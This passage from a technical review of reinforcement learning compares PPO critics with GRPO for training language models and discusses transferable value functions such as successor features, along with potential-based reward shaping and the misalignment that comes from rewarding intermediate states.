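PPO and its critic were standard when companies first trained language models on human preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the reasoning model of that name, used GRPO instead, mainly because a critic is usually about as large as the policy and takes a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that PPO was very sensitive to λ. At 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but at 1.0 it did nearly as well.

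Most of the replication projects listed in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) follow DeepSeek in using GRPO, though a few, such as TinyZero, use PPO.

The trouble with λ = 0.95 comes largely from the length of the responses. The weight of the final reward shrinks by a factor of λ with every token, so a token 100 places from the end gets only 0.6% of it. At 1,000 places almost nothing is left, and the credit depends entirely on the critic's predictions. Later studies therefore adjust λ to the length L of each response:

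$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The first token then receives about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ of the final reward, whatever the length. This is 14% for α = 0.5 and 51% for α = 1.5.

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that DeepSeek compared only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1.0. They tried λ = 0.999888, which leaves the first of 8,192 tokens with about 40% of the final reward, and the model earned clearly more reward in training than with λ = 1.

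GRPO may also spread credit less crudely than its formula suggests. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that calculating an update through a language model's attention layers, which connect each token to earlier ones, already carries some information about future reward back to those earlier tokens.

Groups of attempts have their own drawbacks, which grow with the length of the task. Training cannot use a group until its slowest attempt has finished, and some environments allow only one attempt. The agent also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 will contain no successes.

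### More accurate critics

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary critics predict badly because they must answer in one step. Judging a half-finished solution may require working through much of the rest, but a network that outputs a number immediately does only a fixed amount of computation. When they trained such critics to predict the success of a single unchanging model, critics with 14 billion parameters did about as badly as ones with 0.6 billion. The results also varied widely between random seeds.

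An alternative, GenAC, uses a critic that writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. The critic also receives the policy's size and recent success rate, because the right prediction depends on which policy is solving the problem. GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129 when simply prompted to make these predictions, while the trained critic, a much smaller model, reached 0.051. In one example, the critic's prediction fell from 0.6 to 0.1 at the step where the policy rejected a valid solution.

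The gain for the policy was modest. Shan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps with each method and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO averaged 50.0% over three runs, PPO with an ordinary critic averaged 50.9%, and a single run of GenAC scored 51.9%. GenAC's lead over the ordinary critic came entirely from two small tests, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems), and the two methods were about level on the other four. GenAC also needed about 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO, including the critic's initial training, so the comparison shows faster progress per training step but not per unit of computation.

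Venkatraman and colleagues made the critic's task easier by giving it information that the policy did not have. They could do this because only the policy is needed after training. In Sudoku, the policy filled in one cell at a time, while the critic had the solved grid. Without that grid, the critic would have had to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a move was correct. In other tasks, the critic received the reference answer, or the other attempts in the group and their rewards.

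With λ = 1, this extra information does not bias the update as long as it does not depend on the action the critic is helping to judge. A reference answer meets this condition, but the test results of the same attempt do not, because they partly depend on the action.

Runs with informed critics earned more training reward than runs with ordinary critics in all four experiments, most clearly in Sudoku. They also beat runs using the group average in the three experiments that included it. Runs with an ordinary critic did worse than group-average runs in Sudoku and slightly worse in a task about predicting what programs do. The compared runs used the same number of attempts but not the same hardware. In Sudoku, the critic runs used six eight-GPU machines and the group-average runs used four.

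They also tried combining the two approaches in a method called TETHER. It subtracts a weighted mix of the group's average reward and the critic's prediction:

$$b = (1-\rho)\,b_{\text{group}} + \rho V$$

Training starts with ρ = 0 and adjusts it to the mix that best predicts the rewards. TETHER earned more reward than an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It earned more than the group average alone on two tasks, matched it on one, and earned less on Sudoku.

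However, a more accurate critic does not always produce a better policy. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared a critic that was given the reference answer and solution to each mathematics problem with one that was not. By the last token of a response, the first critic accounted for 97% of the variation in reward and the second for 53%. Yet the policies trained with them differed by at most 0.9 points on held-out problems from the training collection, and by 0.3 on separate benchmarks.

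### More stable critics

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, investigated why critic-based training often breaks down. They found that critics sometimes predicted impossible rewards, below 0 or above 1, so they limited the output to between 0 and 1. They also stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size. When a model already succeeds almost every time, the true advantages are close to zero, and rescaling turns small errors into large updates.

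With these changes and a few existing techniques, training with one attempt per problem matched or beat training with groups of 16 attempts per problem, given the same total number of attempts. This held for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 40,300 mathematics problems and for two 30-billion-parameter models trained on a smaller set. Qi and colleagues note that this comparison does not count the extra memory and computation a critic requires.

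Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, developed a similar method for long agent tasks. It trains on each attempt as soon as the attempt finishes and updates the critic twice for every policy update. The method was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

In experiments on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the critic-based method beat an improved version of GRPO on each benchmark. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the model solved 23.0% before training, 27.0% after GRPO and 29.8% with the critic. On AIME 2025, it scored 93.5% with GRPO and 97.3% with the critic. The two methods progressed at a similar rate for about 400 steps before the critic-based one pulled ahead, which suggests that the critic did more than speed up early learning.

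The runs also differed in how many problems each batch covered. Every batch held 128 attempts, which the critic-based method spread over 128 different problems and GRPO over only 16, with eight attempts at each. The wider variety of problems could explain some of the critic-based method's lead, but probably not all of it, because a version that made one attempt per problem and replaced the critic with an average of recent rewards did considerably worse.

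### When a critic is worth its cost

Each of these studies compared the methods at only one or a few batch sizes, where batch size is the number of attempts that go into one update. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size systematically in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

The experiments covered three kinds of task. In the control tasks, a small network learned to balance a pendulum or make a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah run, in episodes of 5, 25 or 200 steps. The network received the sum of the usual step-by-step rewards only at the end of each episode. In the mathematics tasks, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a single answer to each problem. In the terminal tasks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model typed commands into a computer for up to 64 turns. In each setting, PPO and GRPO started from the same policy and used the same update rule,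 apart from how they calculated the advantage.

The table gives the batch size from which GRPO matched or beat PPO. A lower α means PPO relied more on the critic's predictions. "Behind" means GRPO had not caught up at the largest batch tested.

| Task | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | Ahead from 4 | Ahead from 4 | Ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | Ahead from 256 | Ahead from 1,024 | Ahead from 1,024 |
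| Pendulum, 200 steps | Ahead from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | Ahead from 16 | Ahead from 16 | Ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | Ahead from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | Behind |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | Level from 256 | Behind | Behind |
| Mathematics | Ahead from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Level from 2,048 | Level from 2,048 |

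The control results are scores on a fixed set of starting positions in the same task, so they do not measure transfer. The language-model results come from separate benchmarks, where PPO's lead over GRPO was smaller with larger batches. On five mathematics benchmarks, the best version of PPO averaged 43.0% and GRPO 40.3% with batches of 4, compared with 48.2% and 48.1% with batches of 4,096. On two terminal benchmarks, PPO scored 38.8% and GRPO 32.9% with batches of 512, compared with 39.1% and 38.9% with batches of 2,048.

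The savings in computation followed the same pattern. In the terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 used 91 GPU-hours and scored 33.8%, while GRPO needed batches of 512 and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9%. PPO's 91 GPU-hours exclude the critic's initial training, which took about 50 GPU-hours and served several runs. Even with all of that training included, PPO used less than half as many GPU-hours as GRPO. With batches of 2,048, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation.

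### Why larger batches help GRPO more

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by how well each method estimates the best direction in which to change the policy's parameters. The true direction is the average over all possible rollouts, and one batch gives only an estimate of it. They measure the agreement between the two by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. For a batch of B attempts, the expected agreement is approximately

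$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where ν measures the noise in the estimate and c is the agreement that would remain if the batch were infinitely large. Larger batches reduce the effect of noise, but they cannot raise the agreement above c.

Suppose a critic reduces the noise ν from 4,000 to 1,000 but its errors lower c from 1 to 0.8. With batches of 100, the expected agreement is 0.24 for PPO and 0.16 for GRPO. With batches of 10,000, it is 0.76 for PPO and 0.85 for GRPO. The two are equal at a batch size of about 4,300. Relying less on the critic's predictions brings c closer to 1, so PPO stays competitive at larger batch sizes.

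To test this account, the researchers used about two million rollouts to estimate the true direction at each of many points in the control runs. In HalfCheetah, PPO's estimates had a lower c than GRPO's at every point measured after the start of training, and less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise rose from 144 in 5-step episodes to 4,032 in 200-step episodes. GRPO uses one score at the end of each episode, which covers more actions when the episode is longer, so it needs a larger batch to average out the noise.

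The formula predicted the agreement in HalfCheetah with a typical error of only 0.003. But these measurements come only from the control tasks, so the explanation is less certain for language models. It also describes a single update, and over thousands of updates the two methods may lead the agent to different states and so to different policies.

### Speed compared with transfer

Most of these results show that a critic can reduce the number of attempts, training steps or amount of computing power needed. Venkatraman and colleagues measured only reward in training. The other groups also tested their language models on benchmarks outside the training set, but a model can score higher there only because it has learned more by the time of the test. To show that a critic improves transfer, researchers would have to compare models that do equally well on the training tasks and find that the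 one trained with a critic does better on other tasks.

Wei's results allow a rough comparison of this kind, because they include scores on unused tasks from the training collection as well as on separate benchmarks. These are pairs of runs with similar scores on the first measure:

| Task and batch size | Method | Unused tasks from the training collection (%) | Separate benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
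| Mathematics, 1,024 | GRPO | 55.1 | 48.3 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | PPO, α = 1.5 | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Terminal, 512 | GRPO | 61.5 | 32.9 |
| Terminal, 512 | PPO, α = 1.5 | 62.3 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | GRPO | 70.8 | 38.9 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | PPO, α = 0.5 | 69.7 | 39.1 |

In mathematics, PPO shows no advantage in transfer. On the terminal tasks with batches of 512, it leads by almost six points on the separate benchmarks despite a nearly equal score on the familiar tasks. This is the best sign in any of these studies that a critic might improve transfer. But each method was trained only once, and the lead disappears with batches of 2,048.

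The variety of training tasks could also explain that lead. GRPO made 16 attempts at each task, so with batches of 512 it practised on 32 tasks per update and at most 6,400 over the run. PPO made one attempt per task, so it could go through all 14,101 training tasks about seven times. With batches of 2,048, GRPO could also cover the full set. On this explanation, the critic helped only indirectly, by making it practical to learn from a single attempt at each task.

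Qi and colleagues found that faster learning can make transfer worse. They trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems and tracked its score on AIME 2025, which was not part of the training. The model mastered the training problems fastest with λ = 0.99, but its AIME score peaked early and then fell, a decline it avoided when it learned more slowly with λ = 1. Giving the critic the reference answers also sped up training and made the AIME score fall earlier. On the larger set of 40,300 problems, giving the critic the answers improved both training reward and AIME scores, so the harm seems to come from learning a small set of problems too closely.

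On the small set, models trained with and without advantage rescaling reached comparable training rewards, but the one trained without it did better on AIME. How an algorithm uses its critic can therefore affect transfer, though both models had a critic.

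## Value functions that carry over to new tasks

A critic is normally used in a single training run, where it predicts the return of one policy under one reward. If its predictions still held when the task changed, an agent could use them to choose good actions before learning anything about the new task.

An ordinary value function can't carry over to a task with a different reward. Suppose the critic in the key-and-door grid has learned that standing at the door with the key is worth 0.94, and the designer then starts rewarding the agent for fetching a ball instead. The 0.94 combines a prediction about where the agent will go with the reward for getting there, and nobody can recover the two parts from one number.

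### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two parts separate. They write the reward for each step as a weighted sum:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w$$

The features φ are a list of numbers describing what happened in the step, such as how many apples the agent picked up. The weights w are what each feature is worth in the present task. The agent then learns to predict future features instead of future reward:

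$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\phi_t + \gamma\phi_{t+1} + \gamma^2\phi_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

These predictions are the successor features. Each entry is the discounted amount of one feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a and follows policy π from then on. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected return is the same weighted sum of successor features:

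$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

The agent can learn ψ by temporal-difference learning, with features in place of rewards. When the reward changes, it only needs new weights, which it can estimate from a sample of rewards by ordinary regression.

An agent that has learned several tasks has several old policies to draw on. Barreto and colleagues combine them by generalised policy improvement. In every state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of its old policies:

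$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w$$

Suppose an agent walks through two rooms. It can take either three apples or one berry from the first, and either one apple or three berries from the second. The agent learned one policy when only apples were rewarded and another when only berries were. The table shows each policy's undiscounted successor features in the first room and their value under two new rewards.

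| Take now | Then follow | Apples | Berries | Value if apples are worth 1 and berries 2 | Value if apples are worth 1 and berries −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | Apple policy | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Apples | Berry policy | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Berry | Apple policy | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Berry | Berry policy | 0 | 4 | 8 | −4 |

When berries are worth 2, the apple policy earns 4 and the berry policy earns 8. The highest value in that column is 9, for taking the apples, so the agent takes them. In the second room, the apple is worth 1 and the berries are worth 6, so it takes the berries. It earns 9 in total, the maximum possible, without training on the new reward. If berries become harmful, the agent can use the same stored predictions to choose the apples in both rooms.

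Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy does at least as well as every old policy from every state, apart from a penalty for errors in the learned values. They also bound how far it can fall short of the best policy for the new task. This bound grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has learned the best policy. The bound is loose when tasks are long. If the features and weights both have length at most 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, yet a distance of 0.1 allows a shortfall of 20.

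The method did much better than this worst case in four simulated rooms, where the agent collected objects on the way to a goal. The values of the three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in total. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of agents that reused old policies with an earlier method. Those agents earned about twice as much as agents that reused nothing. Features that the agent learned from its first 20 tasks worked about as well as perfect ones.

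In another experiment, a simulated arm trained to reach 4 of 12 target positions also got better at reaching the other 8. However, the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already built in the information relevant to the test.

### When the environment or the reward doesn't fit

Successor features depend on the environment's rules staying the same. If doors start to open with a push instead of a key, their predictions of where a policy leads become wrong, and no choice of weights can correct them. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) partly relaxes this requirement by treating the old environment's successor features as noisy measurements of the new one's.

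The new reward must also be a weighted sum of the old features. If the next task rewards mushrooms and no feature counts them, the agent has no prediction to reuse. Barreto and colleagues point out that a designer can express any reward by making it a feature, but this helps only if the designer knows the reward before training. Vamplew's proposal to give agents separate scores for separate goals has the same limit.

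Vora and Zhang, in *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, allow the new reward to be any known function of the old ones, as long as the environment's rules stay the same. They calculate upper and lower bounds on the values in the new task and use them to discard actions before training starts, so the agent has fewer actions to try as it learns. They prove that this never rules out the best policy if the set of states is finite and the simplified model of the environment is accurate.

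Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, remove the need to choose features. The agent explores without any reward and learns how much time each of a large family of policies will spend in every state. It stores this as the product of two learned lists of numbers. The forward list F depends on the present state, the action and the policy, and the backward list B depends on the state the agent might reach. For a new reward R, the agent calculates

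$$z = \sum_{s'} B(s')\,R(s'), \qquad Q^{\pi_z}(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

Training also makes $\pi_z$ the best policy for the reward that z stands for, so the agent can compute z and start acting at once. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the method's main advantage over successor features is that it doesn't need a separate objective for learning the features.

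The drawback of this method is that it compresses the reward into z. In a grid of 100 squares, a reward is a list of 100 numbers. If z has only 10, many different rewards produce the same z, and the agent behaves identically under all of them. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the method can also fail to find the best policy when that policy is uniformly random.

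The agent also needs broad experience. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) stresses that accurate predictions for all the policies require many observed transitions, and proposes collecting data where the predictions are least certain. According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), forward-backward methods have outperformed successor features across a wider range of settings, but earlier versions did worse when trained on small datasets with little variety.

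### Critics that memorise levels

These methods deal with new rewards in a familiar environment. When the reward stays the same but the level is new, learning accurate values can make an agent generalise worse. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) illustrate this in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* with two levels of the Procgen game Ninja. Both levels begin with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, and the agent should move right in both. The agent receives a reward of 10 at the goal and nothing before. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so with γ = 0.99 the opening positions have values of 7.86 and 6.05.

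The agent sees only part of a level, so it may be unable to tell from the opening view how far away the goal is. If two levels have goals at different distances but their opening views differ only in incidental details, such as a black or a blue background, a critic can predict both values correctly only by using those details to recognise the level. Agents that learn from images usually have one network for both policy and critic, so the same details also influence the choice of action and can mislead the agent on a new level.

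Giving the critic its own network doesn't work well by itself. Cobbe and colleagues had found that agents then learned far worse, even on the training levels, because the policy's updates are too noisy to teach a network to interpret images. Raileanu and Fergus therefore also trained the policy network to predict the advantage, in a method they called DAAC. Wasting one step lowers the expected return by about 0.08 in one of the two Ninja levels and 0.06 in the other, so the advantages differ much less between the levels than the values do. A second version, IDAAC, also trains the policy network so that another network can't predict from the policy network's internal features which of two moments in a level came first.

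The agents trained on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, and the results are averages over ten runs. Each score is a percentage of PPO's score on the same kind of level. PPG is an earlier method that partly separates the policy from the critic, and UCB-DrAC trains on altered copies of the images.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |
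| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC did worse than PPG on the training levels but better on new ones, so faster learning can't explain its lead. The comparisons of PPO and GRPO mostly lacked this kind of evidence. In four games, Raileanu and Fergus also tested a version that had a separate critic but trained its policy network to predict values instead of advantages. It did worse than DAAC on new levels, which suggests that training the policy network to predict value is what harms generalisation.

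They also found that PPO agents trained on more levels generalised better but predicted values less accurately. This correlation is weaker evidence, because training on more levels would improve generalisation anyway, as it did in CoinRun.

DAAC reduces overfitting in the policy, but its critic still memorises training levels. In one Ninja level, the critic's predictions rose almost linearly as the agent approached the goal, as they would if the critic had learned the level's length. Raileanu and Fergus expect the largest gains where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and levels differ in length. They have no firm theory of why predicting the advantage helps.

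Later work supports the separation. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that separate networks still beat a shared network with four times as many parameters, so the benefit doesn't come from extra capacity. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examined how far an update for one observation carries over to others. Updates carried over less in networks trained only to predict value than in networks that also learned the policy, as one would expect if the value-only networks were memorising.

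### General-purpose critics for robots

A critic trained on many tasks has less opportunity to memorise any one of them. To test whether such a critic transfers, *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* left a pretrained robot policy unchanged. At each decision, the policy generated 32 possible movements, and the robot made the one the critic scored highest. Any improvement on an unfamiliar object therefore had to come from the critic.

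The critic transferred mainly to objects that resembled the training objects. When the training set grew to 144 tasks and included soap dispensers and salt shakers, success at picking up wine bottles, which were never in training, rose from 24% to 44%. Training on a spatula helped with a knife more than training on a box did. Updating the policy to favour the critic's choices improved results on average, but success on wine bottles was only 12%, well below the original policy, so the value predictions transferred to this object better than the retrained policy did.

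The critic could build on pretraining because its input included the pretrained policy's internal representation of the scene. All these experiments took place in simulation. On LIBERO, a set of tasks that differ more from one another, training reduced performance on unseen tasks.

In *SeeQ*, Singh, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose critic on real two-armed robots. They started from a model pretrained on images and text, trained it on about 40,000 recorded episodes from 131 robot tasks, and then fine-tuned it on each target task. The critic names the current subtask, such as grasping an object, in words and then predicts the value of a movement for that subtask alone. When the critic chose among eight proposed movements, successes across four tasks rose from 34 to 64 out of 96 attempts.

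They tested variations of the method on a task in which the robot puts a T-shirt on a hanger and hangs it on a rod:

| Critic choosing the movements | Successes in 24 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Small network trained on this task only | 16 |
| Predicts the value of the whole task | 12 |
| No subtask named | 8 |
| No training on other robot tasks | 8 |
| Full method | 22 |

Including experience of other tasks in training made the critic very useful rather than harmful. Without that experience, its predictions were about 3.5 times as sensitive to small changes in the camera images, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the images.

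Subtasks probably help for a related reason. Many tasks include grasping an object, but the time left until a shirt is on its rod depends on the task, much as the distance to the goal depends on the Ninja level. However, a critic that evaluates only the current subtask can assign a high value to a movement that spoils a later subtask, such as knocking over the next item while packing a box. Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned the critic on 97 to 473 episodes of each target task, so they did not show that it works on a task it was not trained on.

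### General-purpose critics for language models

A language model's critic can memorise prompts, as a game-playing agent's critic memorises levels. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *$V_0$*, measured this with three models in training by testing how well critics predicted which prompts a model would solve. A critic's score is the probability that it ranks a solved prompt above a failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary critics scored 0.83 to 0.90 when the test prompts could have appeared earlier in training, but only 0.51 to 0.56 on prompts kept out of training.

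Their alternative, $V_0$, takes as part of its input a record of 256 earlier prompts and whether the model solved each one. It can therefore make predictions for a new or changed model without further training. On the excluded prompts it scored 0.69 to 0.71, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 in the easier test. To stop $V_0$ from predicting from the model's overall strength alone and ignoring the prompt, Zhang and colleagues trained it to rank pairs of prompts for the same model, where overall strength makes no difference. $V_0$ predicts success only before the model starts its answer, so it can't assign credit to steps within that answer.

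The critic that Shan and colleagues trained to reason before giving a score does judge partial answers. They compared its mean squared error with that of an ordinary critic on increasingly unfamiliar problems:

| Test problems | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as training | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH500 (easier mathematics) | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
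| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The reasoning critic's advantage is larger on all three unfamiliar sets. The size of the errors is harder to interpret, since both critics have lower errors on AIME than on familiar problems. This may be because the policy fails most AIME problems, which makes its results easy to predict.

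A reward model can also serve as a critic. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models to predict their own final score after every token. One of these models, kept unchanged during PPO training, replaced the usual critic with comparable results and 27% less peak memory. The paper tests transfer between collections of human preferences, not between reinforcement learning tasks. Given only the first half of each response, a model picked the better of two responses 84.6% of the time on the collection it was trained on, and 71.1% and 58.0% on two others. Its accuracy on complete responses fell by a similar amount, so its early predictions transferred about as well as its final scores.

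### Portable and brittle values

Value functions carry over most reliably when the part that changes between tasks is a separate input. Successor features take the new reward as a list of weights, and $V_0$ takes a record of the new model's past performance. The rest of the prediction can then stay the same if it concerns something both tasks share, such as the layout of a building or the way to grip a handle. A value function is brittle when its single output has to depend on details of particular levels or prompts, because the network can then reduce its error by recognising them.

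Sutskever credited a robust value function for people's ability to generalise. In the robot experiments, critics were robust because of varied tasks and pretrained representations, which are also the reasons usually given for why a policy generalises.

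## Process rewards for intermediate steps

Process rewards add to the reward an agent receives, whereas a value function helps the agent by predicting reward without changing it. In the key-and-door grid, for example, the agent gets 0.2 for taking the key and 0.2 for opening the door. These additions can change which policy earns the most reward, and if they do, an agent that learns that policy perfectly has learned the wrong task.

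### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a family of extra rewards that never cause this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the grid, the potential could be 0 without the key, 0.2 with the key in hand and 0.4 once the door is open. If the agent drops the key, it then loses the reward it got for picking it up.

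Adding up the extra rewards along a rollout of T steps, with the usual discounting, shows why the best policy stays the same:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential to zero whenever a rollout ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent does not choose its starting state, so this term shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. In the grid, Φ(s₀) is 0, so the 15-step rollout still has a return of 0.86. Ignoring discounting, the agent receives an extra 0.4 before the last step and loses it on the last step, which earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

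With a plain bonus for picking up the key, the agent never pays anything back. The table compares the two with γ = 0.99.

| Move | Plain bonus | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0.2 | 0.198 |
| Drop it | 0 | −0.2 |
| Repeat both moves forever (discounted total) | 10.05 | 0 |

An agent that starts this cycle at step 5 and never stops earns about 9.6, counted from the start of the rollout, while one that collects both bonuses and finishes the task earns 1.2. The best policy under the plain bonus is therefore to stay in the first room, repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar case in which a cyclist earns a bonus for balancing on the way to a distant goal. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles.

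*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the converse, that apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of extra reward is safe in every environment. A designer who knows more about the environment can still use other kinds. For example, the plain bonus would do no harm in this grid if the agent could not drop the key.

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, rely on an assumption of this kind. They train a classifier to distinguish steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones, and reward the agent for steps that resemble those in successful attempts. They prove that if each action always has the same result in a given state, a policy that maximises this reward also maximises the original one. With the extra reward, fine-tuning of a pretrained robot policy converged about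 twice as fast, and the policy learned some tasks that it had failed to learn from the end-of-task reward alone.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent receiving potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no such rewards but adds the potentials to its initial value estimates. The potential therefore acts as an initial hint about which states are promising, and experience can correct a bad hint.

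The theorem of Ng and colleagues covers only the task the agent trains on. If the searching policy and the replaying policy earn the same return on the training layouts, they will still earn equal returns after a potential-based reward is added, and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will learn the one that works on new layouts.

### The ordering condition

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give a condition that applies to any process reward on a particular task. They study what they call agentic in-context learning, in which an agent with fixed parameters chooses actions and adapts to their results. Let h be everything that has happened so far in an attempt. Every policy that is best for the process reward is also best for the final outcome exactly when

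$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{process}}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{\text{outcome}}(h)\quad\text{at every } h$$

where each 𝒜 is the set of best actions under that reward. "Best" here refers to all the reward still to come, so looking at the score of a single step is not enough to check the condition. With the plain bonus, the best action for an agent holding the key is to drop it, which is not among the best actions for reaching the goal.

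Rewarding only the first pickup fixes the problem in this grid, but may not work if the task changes. Suppose the designer adds layouts in which the door is already open, the goal is ten steps away and fetching the key takes four extra steps. Going straight to the goal earns 0.90. Fetching the key first earns 0.87 for the goal and about 0.19 for the bonus, so the best policy is to take the detour. A potential-based bonus would still favour the direct route.

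In Wu's experiments, small networks had to identify a hidden target by choosing among tools of varying cost and reliability. The task was simple enough to calculate the best policy exactly. Networks trained on final outcomes learned to choose differently from networks trained on step scores. When the researchers brought the step scores closer to satisfying the ordering condition, the networks' choices shifted towards the best ones for the outcome.

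### Means treated as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly an agent can perform when a designer rewards a useful intermediate state for its own sake. The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it receives a reward of 0. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches an intermediate state, where it receives −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, where it receives a large reward M before returning to the common state. The aim is to maximise average reward per step over an unlimited time.

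With M = 100 and ε = 1/98, a full cycle lasts 100 steps on average. Suppose the designer notices that the agent always passes through the intermediate state before reaching the goal, and raises the intermediate state's reward from −1 to 5, a twentieth of M.

| Policy | True reward per step | Reward per step after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Move on to the goal each time | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

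The agent that maximises the altered reward stays in the intermediate state forever and earns −1 per step, the worst possible result in this environment. With a bonus of M/20, this happens whenever a full cycle takes more than 21 steps, however large M is. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that if the designer's reward mixes the true reward with any fixed positive share of the value function, the best policy under that reward earns −1 when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

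The problem arises because the agent can't return often to the high-reward state but can stay indefinitely in an intermediate state that is valuable only because of what comes next. Using the same 5 as a potential would remove the incentive to stay. Ignoring discounting, the agent would gain 5 when it enters the intermediate state, get nothing for staying and lose 5 when it leaves.

Designers can make this mistake without adding a bonus by hand if they learn the reward from people's choices, because those choices reflect what people expect to happen later. Someone comparing two short clips of a robot may prefer the one that ends with the key in its grip, although holding a key is worth nothing in itself. A standard learning method assumes the preferred clip already contained more reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and choose by value in this way, then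 with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. They expect the problem to occur in realistic environments but prove it only for the three-state example.

### Scoring the steps of a language model

A designer can list the useful steps in a small grid, but not those in a written solution to a mathematics problem. Researchers train a process reward model to score each step of the solution, and they have tried several sources of training scores.

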